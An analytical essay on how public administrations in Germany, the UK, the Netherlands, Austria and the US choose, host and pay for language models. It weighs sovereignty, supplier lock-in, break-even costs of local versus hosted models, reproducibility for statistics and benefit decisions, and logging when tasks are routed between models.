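Officials choosing a language model mostly look at how well it works and what it costs. For *Digitale Souveränität und grosse Sprachmodelle in der Bundesverwaltung*, Wachsmann, Goldacker and colleagues (2025) asked German federal projects in February 2025 to divide 100 points among their reasons for choosing a model. The 33 projects that used a language model gave an average of about 20 points to performance and about 12 to cost. They gave fewer points to being able to switch models and almost none to influence over the supplier.

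Most of these projects nevertheless used open-weight models. Eleven had chosen a version of Meta's Llama, seven Mistral, three DeepSeek and only five OpenAI. Seventeen ran the model locally. Projects that have downloaded a model hardly have a supplier to influence, which probably explains the lowest score. Despite the widespread use of open weights, only 11 of the 33 projects could switch freely between models from different suppliers.

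Dalerci and colleagues, who work with German public bodies, describe a less orderly process. In their experience, officials often follow media coverage of a new release or assume that a German model must be better at German. The survey found little sign of a preference for European models. Both accounts could be true, because few officials would name media coverage on a form that asks for their criteria.

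### Private models at a British trade department

The UK's Department for Business and Trade chose self-hosted models to protect confidential data. *Using self-hosted Large Language Models (LLMs) securely in Government* (Lambert, 2025) explains that its analysts wanted powerful models to find topics in free trade agreements, extract data from long documents, analyse consultation responses and measure sentiment in parliamentary debates, but could not risk exposing trade negotiations or personal data from businesses.

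Some teams already ran open models, but only on ordinary processors, which are too slow for the larger ones. So the department rented graphics processors through SageMaker, an Amazon service, and connected them to its internal data platform, which is isolated from the public internet and admits only authorised users. Lambert's team asked several projects which models they needed, so that the projects could share them, and wrote a small software package for sending work to the models.

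Lambert calls this self-hosting, although the model runs on Amazon's machines. The department can keep the same weights for as long as it likes, and no model developer sees its prompts. But it depends on an American company for the hardware, which might matter to a department that negotiates trade agreements with the United States.

Fifteen people took part in the first trial, which ran without critical problems. Lambert names cost as one of the biggest challenges, and her team was testing whether larger models would run acceptably on smaller machines. Her account, which ends with that trial, is good evidence that a department can set up such a service, but not that the service could handle thousands of users. The department also gave up the best closed models for this work, and Lambert reports no test of how much accuracy it lost by doing so.

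### KIPITZ and the German AI cloud

Germany's federal government built a shared AI platform, KIPITZ, so that agencies don't each have to buy and run their own servers. ITZBund, the federal IT service provider, runs it. According to the OECD policy database entry *AI Plattform "KIPITZ"* (2025), the finance ministry, the Chancellery's data lab and a federal AI advice centre manage it jointly.

*Nachnutzung generativer KI-Systeme* (Tiemann and Wachsmann, 2026) compared KIPITZ with six other German systems as they stood in October 2025. KIPITZ offered about 50 models on ITZBund's servers, and each agency decided which to use. Staff could transcribe recordings or search their own documents, and agencies could write and share applications. One installation had clearance for the lowest level of German classified information. Agencies could also use public cloud models for non-critical work or to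 gain initial experience.

An agency works out with ITZBund how many graphics processors it needs and pays for them. ITZBund runs the hardware centrally and credits the agency with a number of tokens. Sharing the processors keeps them in use more of the time than if each agency had its own.

Other German governments chose differently:

| System | Where its models ran in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| KIPITZ, federal government | ITZBund's servers, with cloud models for uncritical work |
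| NRW.Genius, North Rhine-Westphalia | State servers or a cloud, depending on how sensitive the data are |
| AIGude, Hesse | Mixtral 8x7B on five processors at the state's IT provider |
| LLMoin, Hamburg | OpenAI models on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with local models planned |
| MUCGPT, Munich | GPT-4.1 on Azure |

Hesse and Munich made opposite trade-offs between the strength of the model and the data officials could use with it. Hesse's officials could search internal state documents, but the model was almost two years old. Munich's officials had a much stronger model, but the city did not let them enter personal data, so they had to remove personal details from a resident's letter before using the model to answer it.

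In May 2026 the digital ministry signed contracts for a national AI cloud, with KIPITZ among its first applications. Citing the EU tender notices, Cornelißen (2026) reports in *KI-Cloud und GovTech* that the contracts drew six bids, went to T-Systems and SVA, and are worth up to €249.6 million over up to four years. cloudmagazin (2026) reports that the contracts include open-source requirements and that no part went to a large American cloud company.

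In Langkamp's *Telekom to Build Sovereign AI Platform for the German Federal Government*, the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said that the services would run on "infrastructure that we control ourselves", but the same announcement describes the infrastructure as Telekom's. The German state is Telekom's largest shareholder, and an American president can't simply order the company to stop. But ITZBund could keep an old model on its own server without anyone's permission, whereas on the new cloud it will need a contract that allows this. The government is giving up some direct control to get a service that states and towns can also use.

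### The Dutch criteria

Officials who ask for an "open" or "European" model may not agree on what they mean. TNO's *Open and European language models* (2026), from a Dutch research organisation, offers them definitions. It places models on five levels of openness and uses three tests of whether a model is European:

- An organisation established in Europe and subject to European law develops or directs the model.
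- The data and the infrastructure comply with EU rules, and the data ideally come from Europe.
- The developer trained the model on European languages, which may also carry European values.

A model may meet only some of an agency's criteria. Mistral is French but keeps its training data secret, while Apertus has well-documented data but comes from outside the EU. A ministry whose tender asks only for a "European" model could end up in a dispute with either developer over whether its model qualifies. Choosing a European supplier does not guarantee a contract either. *Rahmenvertrag vom Tisch* (Gerke, 2026) reported that Germany had withdrawn from a planned framework contract with Mistral and SAP.

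Sovereignty is the deciding argument for TNO, which considers it essential to encourage open-source and European alternatives. An agency that applied all three tests strictly would rule out nearly all of the most capable models. It can compromise, however, because TNO's selection criteria also cover technical specifications and intended use, and the agency decides which criteria matter most.

Austria has acted on a similar preference. Digital Austria describes a shared service at the federal computing centre that uses European models and can add others when needed. It treats data separately if no law or contract requires the government to keep them secret.

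### One menu for American agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA) prioritized speed and choice when it launched USAi in August 2025. Agencies could try models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in one place. Meta's models had public weights, but agencies used them as a hosted service, like the others.

USAi's weakness became clear in March 2026, when GSA suspended Anthropic's models for every agency at once. Agencies could switch to another supplier's model the same day, which would have been harder with a contract for Claude alone. But they could no longer use USAi to rerun earlier work done with Claude, for example if a person appealed in April about a case on which an official had used Claude in February. Agencies gave up control over which models stayed available in return for a service that was free for its first year.

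### What the rules ask for

Two April 2025 memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, set the main AI rules for US agencies outside national security. M-25-21 covers the use of AI and M-25-22 covers its purchase, and neither requires open weights.

To avoid lock-in, OMB tells agencies to seek contract terms on knowledge transfer, portable data and models, clear licences and transparent prices. Portability is harder to get for models than for data, because a supplier of a closed model can hand over an agency's prompts and logs when the contract ends but will rarely hand over the weights. Suppliers also must not train commercial models on an agency's non-public data without the agency's explicit consent.

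The rules on testing are strictest for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Agencies had until April 2026 to meet the minimum standards, which include testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. If an agency can't see the model or its data, OMB lets it use black-box testing, which means sending in queries and checking the answers.

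In December 2025, OMB memo M-26-04 added documentation rules to carry out an executive order on "unbiased" AI. Agencies must obtain documents such as an acceptable use policy and a model card, along with a way for users to report bad output. Under the order, suppliers can show compliance by disclosing a system prompt, and OMB must avoid demanding weights where practicable. Accepting the prompt instead of the weights is reasonable for most agencies, since the prompt is easier to read and just as likely to explain an odd answer.

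European guidance starts from dependence on foreign suppliers. In 2021, the German council that coordinates federal and state IT set three goals: being able to switch, being able to shape systems, and having influence over suppliers. Wachsmann and colleagues explain that an agency can switch only if acceptable alternatives exist and it has built its system so that it can replace a part in reasonable time and at reasonable cost.

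The federal projects scored only about 40 out of 100 for being able to switch models. This slightly understates their ability to switch, because the score also depends on whether a project publishes its own application as open source, which an agency doesn't have to do to replace the model inside it.

In October 2025, the European Commission published a Cloud Sovereignty Framework that rates cloud services on eight objectives, including exposure to foreign law and dependence on foreign supply chains. Public buyers in the EU can also use voluntary template clauses for AI contracts. The version for high-risk systems requires the supplier to provide technical documentation and support record-keeping, and a lighter version covers other systems.

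Rodas Gaiter, Meder and colleagues, who work for city governments including those of Bogotá, Paris and Austin, make similar recommendations. They advise cities to publish their requirements, evaluation criteria and contract terms, to rely less on black-box algorithms and to prefer open models. They also warn that being able to verify a system doesn't mean that anyone is monitoring it.

### When a local service pays for itself

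A hosted model costs more the more an agency uses it, while a local service costs nearly the same whether it is busy or idle. The volume at which they cost the same is

break-even volume in millions of tokens = yearly cost of the local service ÷ hosted price per million tokens

If a local service costs $300,000 a year and a hosted model costs $3 per million tokens, the break-even volume is 100 billion tokens a year.

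The $3 figure is realistic for GPT-4.1, the model that Munich used. OpenAI launched it in 2025 at $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens. A job with four input tokens for every output token costs $3.20 per million tokens. Sorting consultation responses costs little more than $2 per million, because nearly all the tokens are input.

Hesse's system used five processors for the language model and one for searching documents. At an assumed but plausible rental price of $2.50 an hour each, the six would cost about $131,000 a year. One engineer at an assumed $170,000 would bring the total to roughly $300,000. *Looking at local AI models*, from Nava, a contractor that works for American public bodies, lists the absence of per-token charges as an advantage but counts fine-tuning and version management as extra work for anyone who runs models on more than a laptop.

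Staffing and the choice of hosted model change the result a great deal:

| Assumptions | Yearly cost of local service | Hosted price per million tokens | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| One engineer | $300,000 | $3 | 100 billion tokens |
| A quarter of one engineer's time | $174,000 | $3 | 58 billion |
| Five engineers, for round-the-clock cover | $981,000 | $3 | 327 billion |
| One engineer, compared with a cheap hosted open-weight model | $300,000 | $0.50 | 600 billion |

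The local service must also be able to process that many tokens. Suppose it can handle 10,000 a second. At full capacity all year, it would process 315 billion tokens at about $0.95 per million. If it ran at full capacity only during 220 eight-hour working days, a fifth of the hours in a year, it would process 63 billion tokens at about $4.70 per million, so the hosted model would still be cheaper. At half that load, the local service would cost about $9.50 per million.

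An office assistant has this pattern of use. Suppose 10,000 employees each send 20 requests a day, and each request uses 2,500 tokens. The agency would use 110 billion tokens a year, just above the break-even volume, and a hosted model would cost $330,000. But employees would need about 17,000 tokens a second during office hours, so the agency would have to rent a second set of processors and pay about $430,000. It could recover some of that by running large batch jobs on the processors at night, or by sharing them with other agencies, as KIPITZ does.

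Small jobs cost far less on a hosted model than on a processor that runs all year. The 20,000 responses to a planning consultation, at 1,200 tokens each including the instructions, would cost $72 on the hosted model. Fifteen people using tokens at the same rate as the office employees would use about $500 worth a year. The British trade department's analysts process longer documents and may use many times more, but saving money can't have been the reason for building a private service for 15 people. An agency that wants open weights for a small job can rent a processor for a day instead of running one all year.

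The German AI cloud shows the same relationship on a national scale. The contract's maximum value averages €62.4 million a year, which would buy about 21 trillion tokens at €3 per million. Dalerci and colleagues put the number of people in German public service at about 5.4 million. To use all 21 trillion tokens, each of them would need to use about 17,500 every working day, or seven requests of 2,500 tokens, and many of them are teachers and police officers. The comparison is a little unfair, because the contract also pays for development tools and the ministry may never spend the maximum. But Germany would struggle to justify the contract by savings on tokens alone.

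### Statistics, drafts and benefit decisions

Suppose a statistics office sorts job descriptions into occupations every quarter and publishes the totals. It should normally choose an open-weight model, fine-tune it on descriptions that staff have already coded, and archive the fine-tuned model. Some extra errors are acceptable if they stay the same each quarter. The job descriptions may be confidential, but the office can publish the prompt, the model's hash and its error rates, and let approved researchers rerun a sample.

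The office will eventually have to replace the model because new occupations appear. It should then run both models on the same quarter's data. If the old model puts 12.0 per cent of jobs in care work and the new one 12.6, readers will know that 0.6 percentage points of the next change come from the method, not the labour market.

A hosted closed model is easiest to justify for an internal drafting assistant. Users benefit whenever the model improves, and an official reads and edits every draft, so it hardly matters if the same prompt gives different wording next month. The agency mainly has to keep secret material out of the assistant or provide a local model for it.

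When agencies use AI to draft text, problems are more likely to concern disclosure. According to the preamble to a parliamentary question in the Bundestag, Wildberger's ministry did not specifically tell newspapers that it had used AI for guest articles. The *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, which does not publish original articles containing AI-generated text, removed one of them from its website, and would have had the same reason to do so if the ministry had run the model on its own server.

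Support for benefit decisions is the hardest of the three because accuracy and control may conflict. An archived open-weight model lets the agency rerun any case on appeal, but in the earlier hardship loan example the weaker model led to 400 more wrong decisions a year. If tests on the agency's own cases show a gap that large, the agency should choose the more accurate model even if it is closed, because avoiding wrong refusals matters more than being able to reproduce them exactly. It should then make the supplier promise to keep that version running until the appeals are over. If the supplier won't, or if the difference in accuracy is small, the archived open-weight model is the better choice.

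The agency can also give the model a smaller job, such as summarising a claimant's file and citing the page for each fact. The official can check each citation, and still makes the decision and gives the reasons for it. Agencies have little experience of giving models a larger role. Tiemann and Wachsmann note that the German applications they studied were general assistants that agencies had not yet built into formal procedures.

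### Sending different tasks to different models

An agency can use different models for different kinds of data. The NRW.Genius platform sorts data into three levels of protection. Requests with sensitive or personal data go to models on the state's own servers, those with a normal need for protection can go to approved cloud models, and those that need no protection go to models on Azure. Each organisation that uses the platform can set where its data at each level are processed.

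Choosing a local or cloud model in advance for a whole organisation or task is safer than using software to sort each text. Suppose 5,000 of the 20,000 consultation responses contain sensitive details and a filter detects 99 per cent of them. The other 50 would still go to the cloud. The ministry could avoid this by processing the whole consultation on the local model, but it would then be using a weaker model for 15,000 responses that didn't need the protection.

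Splitting responses between a local and a hosted model can distort statistics even when neither model changes. Suppose the local model identifies 80 per cent of the responses that oppose a proposal, the hosted model identifies 90 per cent, and each correctly labels 95 per cent of the other responses. True opposition is 30 per cent in both rounds of a consultation. In the first round, the local model handles a fifth of the responses, and the ministry measures 29.9 per cent opposition. In the second, more people mention their health, so the local model handles half, and measured opposition falls to 29.0 per cent. With about 20,000 responses in each round, the change in routing lowers the count of opponents by about 180. To prevent this, the ministry needs separate error rates for each model and must correct each model's count before adding them together.

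If a benefits office uses a weaker local model only for applications with medical details, sick applicants will get more wrong recommendations than healthy ones. Protecting their data is sensible, but the office should use one model for every application of the same kind so that it doesn't treat sick applicants worse.

A log entry that gives only the platform name, "KIPITZ", could refer to any of about 50 models. For each request, the agency therefore needs to log the exact model and version, the rule that selected it and that rule's version, and whether a second model took over because the first was busy or refused. It also needs to track separate retirement dates for the hosted and local models, since a supplier may withdraw the hosted one while the local one is still running.

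Agencies need to take particular care with software that sends requests to a cloud model whenever the local server is full, because it could send out confidential files. It could also assign two applicants different models only because they applied at different times of day. A drafting assistant can switch models to save its users a wait, but benefit applications should stay in the queue until the local server has capacity.
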